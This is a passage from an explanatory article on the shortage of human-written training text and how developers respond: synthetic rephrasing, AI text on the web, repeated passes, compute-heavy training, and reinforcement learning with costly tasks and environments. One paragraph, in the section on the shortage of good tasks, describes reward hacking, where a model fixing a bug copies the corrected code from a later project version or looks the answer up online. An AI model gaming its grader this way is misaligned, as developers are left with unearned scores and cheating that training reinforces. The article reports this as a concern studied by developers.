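The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small training runs and higher in larger ones. Bigger models didn't necessarily write better training text. Text rephrased by an 8-billion-parameter model was better than text rephrased by a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one, and its Wikipedia-style text was consistently worse.

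If a fivefold to tenfold saving held for the largest models, it would delay the exhaustion of human text by about 1.8 to 2.6 years, but that is probably too optimistic. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages for comparison, so some of the gain may come from cleaning up bad text, which the estimate of the effective stock already accounts for. Their models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and larger models in the study tolerated synthetic text less well. They tested only one round of training, so the results can't rule out a slow decline over many generations.

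Synthetic text may still be useful for some purposes, despite the textbooks' poor results. Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model whose training data were about 40% synthetic, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science, according to Tramel. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict general text, which is a different goal. Synthetic text seems most useful for teaching particular skills. It is less suited to covering everything a general model should know, because somebody has to think of all the topics first, whereas the web already contains them.

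Developers now use synthetic text on a large scale. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that a data company generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, Arcee's 2026 model with 400 billion parameters. About 6.5 trillion of them were rephrased web pages, and most of the rest were rephrased text in other languages and code. If all of this material went into the full mixture of 20 trillion tokens, around 40% of the mixture was synthetic. Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens from that mixture, so only about 10 trillion would have come from other sources, which is no more than the largest training sets held in 2024.

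### AI text that developers don't choose

Developers who rephrase web pages know which pages they used and how much of the result goes into training, but nobody knows how much of the text in a new web crawl came from a model. To estimate this, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on 490,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl had saved since January 2021, for the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT, the share was 35%.

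The second figure is less certain. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns that these pages aren't a random sample. Both figures include pages that a person wrote and a model edited. The detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and nearly all of those must have been false alarms. A developer who discarded every flagged page would therefore lose little human writing, though some AI text would get through.

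This hardly matters for the 2028 forecast, because removing a tenth of the stock brings the date forward by about six weeks. The effect on future text is more serious, because a shrinking share of what people add to the web is the kind of fresh, human-made data that kept Alemohammad's image generators from declining. Conditions on the web are milder than in the worst experiments, since the older human text is still there and people choose which AI text to publish. But a model can learn about new events only from new text, and some of the best new text comes from news sites, where the blocking of AI crawlers has grown fastest.

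## Getting more from the same text: repetition, smaller models and reasoning

A developer that can't find new text can still get more from the text it has by training on it several times, improving its training methods, or teaching the finished model to spend longer on each problem.

### Repeated passes

Most developers of large language models used to train on their text only once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), whose lead author Jones interviewed, tested how much further passes help by training more than 400 models on up to 900 billion tokens. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a same-sized model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

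They fitted a formula in which each repetition is worth about a fifteenth less than the one before. If a training set has U distinct tokens, and the model goes over them R more times after the first pass, the equivalent amount of fresh text is

U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

R* determines how quickly repeated text loses its value, and it was about 15 in the experiments. Four passes means three repeats (R = 3), which makes the text worth 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 3.7, times as much as a single pass. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and more passes can never raise this above 16 times.

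That ceiling is probably too high. Under the formula, extra passes never do harm, but Muennighoff and colleagues saw some heavily repeated runs get worse partway through training. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared repeated runs with runs on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text, but after that the value fell much faster than the formula predicts. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. With R* = 15, the formula puts that point at about 25 passes.

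If each pass after the first is worth half as much, five passes are worth 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times the original text, and ten passes are worth 5.5 times. This is close to the most the 2028 forecast allows for repetition, so the forecast already includes this gain.

Chai and Xiong also found that larger models tolerate less repetition when the amount of text is fixed. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A developer that has run out of text and wants to build a larger model would face this problem.

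Repetition compares well with some kinds of artificial data. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) gave each model a fixed amount of compute and 100 million tokens of web text. They used part of that compute to train some models first on abstract patterns, such as nested brackets. The models that used all of it for repeated passes over the web text predicted ordinary text better.

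### Training with little text and plenty of compute

If compute keeps growing and text doesn't, training methods that use compute inefficiently start to make sense. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested this with 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as 1,400 average books. With ordinary settings, too many passes over the text or too many parameters made the models worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of passes for each. The models were overfitting, or learning the quirks of particular passages instead of patterns that also hold in new text.

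Two established techniques, weight decay and ensembling, helped. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero throughout training, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its text. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this stronger weight decay, larger models kept improving, and the team could estimate the loss of an infinitely large one. Ensembling involves training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each model starts from different random numbers and may learn different patterns. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

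The team estimated that combining these methods would let a developer match the best result of the standard approach with 5.17 times less text. The standard approach already included repeated passes, so this gain is in addition to any from repetition. At full scale, it would delay the exhaustion of human text by almost two years. But that estimate assumes unlimited compute, and an ensemble takes a lot of compute to run. The team reduced the compute needed by training one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, which kept 83% of the benefit.

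The larger doubt is whether the gain would hold at scale, since Llama 3's training set was 75,000 times the size of this one. Kim and colleagues expect it to persist with more text, but this is an extrapolation. Two papers from October 2026 take the work further without settling the question. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that ensembles kept improving as compute increased, but its main result used only 100 million tokens. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) used up to 3 billion tokens and models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but Llama 3's training set was still 5,000 times larger.

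Min did not test ensembles, but found another way to delay overfitting. A training program normally processes a large batch of text before each adjustment to the model. With smaller batches and a few other changes, the best number of passes for the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 8 to 32. The drawback is that training takes longer, because each adjustment has to wait for the one before it and extra chips help only up to a point. Min extrapolates that training a 70-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens could take more than 20 years.

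### Efficiency gains and smaller models

Training methods also improve in ways unrelated to repetition. Anson Ho and colleagues, whose study Nature cites, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a developer in December 2026 would need an eighth of the compute that the same result took when the article appeared. If both runs were compute-optimal, the later one would need about 35% of the text, because the optimal amount of text grows with the square root of compute.

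However, much of the improvement may come from the text itself. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data sets cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together, they cut it by a factor of 44 in six years, equivalent to halving it about every 13 months.

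Their largest runs used millions of times less compute than GPT-4 is thought to have used, so the split may be different for leading models. If it is similar, most of the apparent gain in efficiency came from collecting, choosing and cleaning text. Developers can't rely on that to replace a large supply of text, because good filtering needs a lot of text to choose from.

Jones suggested that the field might move from big, general models to smaller, specialised ones. This hasn't happened among the most capable models, although efficiency gains would seem to support the idea by making small models more capable. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, had set a record on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also general-purpose, had roughly matched it.

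The part about size is harder to judge. Kimi K2 takes as little compute to run as a much smaller model, because few of its parameters are active at once, but with a trillion parameters in total it is still a large model. It was also trained on about as much text as Llama 3, so it is not an example of a model that needs less.

### How reasoning models learn

Andy Zou's suggestion that models should reflect more on what they already know has held up better. The article's example was OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and programming problems with answers that a program could check. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI in January 2026, say o1 started a wave of training by reinforcement learning.

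In this kind of training, a model attempts the same problem many times, and a grader scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, because the model's own attempts serve as training material. Over many problems, models learn habits such as checking their work and starting again when an approach fails.

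The resulting model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which takes extra compute every time someone uses it but no new human text. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a model with 32 billion active parameters needs about 6.4 × 10¹² FLOP for a 100-token reply, and about a hundred times as much if it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning, without any worked solutions from people, had raised its R1-Zero model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek started from a model already pretrained on trillions of tokens, so the method doesn't replace pretraining.

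### The shortage of good tasks

Reinforcement learning needs less human writing, but it needs problems of the right difficulty. If attempts at a task all fail or all succeed, training has no better attempts to reinforce. The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 128. Once the rate reaches about 70%, a developer may replace the task with harder ones, so the supply of useful tasks shrinks as models improve.

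Developers also need environments, the settings where a model works on its tasks. An environment may be a software project with tests to run, or a copy of a shopping website. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a product like the messaging program Slack at around $300,000. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

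This is still much less than developers spend on compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026. They also cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, so a cheap but badly made task can waste more than it cost. Quality is harder to buy than quantity. One company founder said that experts aren't especially hard to find, but that it is hard to manage them and check their work.

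The most common worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model asked to fix a bug may find the corrected code in a later version of the project or look up the solution online. If the grader accepts this, training makes the cheating more likely, so an exploitable grader is more dangerous than one that makes occasional random mistakes. Models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but it remained a top concern.

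The number of tasks developers will need depends on whether skills carry over from one subject to another. Mathematics problems are easy to produce, but another founder found that training on them improved other abilities less. By January 2026, demand was growing for tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and building spreadsheets. Each new kind of work needs its own tasks and graders, and the results are often harder to check than a mathematical answer.

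### Does a shortage of data slow progress or stop it?

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, says in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that limits on text are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. It thinks that progress in 2025 would have been faster with more good text, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace.

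Forethought mainly argues that an intelligence explosion could happen without ever-larger data sets, because better software can produce the same abilities with less compute and less data. Such an explosion would begin when AI systems took over most AI research and made progress faster and faster. But Forethought expects two new difficulties. AI systems would have to create better examples than human experts can supply, and to master new techniques that nobody had written about.

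Forethought argues that these difficulties would lengthen each stage of progress by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive stages would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they last 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. But this conclusion depends on the proportion staying the same. If the first stage were not delayed, the second took twice as long and the third took four times as long, all three would last 12 months and progress would no longer accelerate.

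Patel and Han's results, published on the same day, weaken that assumption. If better data produced most of the past gains in efficiency, future gains may be harder to get once AI systems surpass the experts who supply it. Forethought acknowledges that better data may explain much of the past improvement, but expects the resulting slowdown to be fairly small. It is more worried about the period before AI can automate AI research. If reinforcement learning carries over poorly between tasks, developers may have to build tasks for most parts of a researcher's job, which could cause a significant delay.

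The latest report from AI100, a study of AI that Stanford University publishes every five years, seems more pessimistic. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, says its first finding is that scaling drove the main advances in generative AI but is now running into limits on data and compute, and that cutting-edge work is shifting towards reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that the study's panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

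The two disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that a shortage of good text is holding back pretraining, and they expect progress from other methods. The AI100 panel also thinks the next five years could be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. Compute is a bigger problem than data for Forethought's forecast. Forethought says slow growth in compute could very plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion, and leaves that question outside its argument about data.

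### Measured progress since 2024

Neither of the main public measures of AI capability shows a slowdown so far. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend of 14 points a year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

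But METR's tasks are mostly software problems, and the 27-hour result is for tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning. Other work may be improving less. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on these two measures with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure rose between June and October, but much more slowly than in the forecasts Naam criticises.

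These measures can't show which response to the data shortage produced the gains. A new model may combine more compute, better-chosen text, more synthetic data, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Reasoning models have improved faster on Epoch AI's index than models without reasoning training, which suggests that reasoning matters a great deal. But developers probably give reasoning models their best data and most of their compute. To separate the causes, a developer would have to train several leading models that differed in only one respect, at enormous expense. Patel and Han could make such a comparison only because their models were tiny, and they tested pretraining alone.
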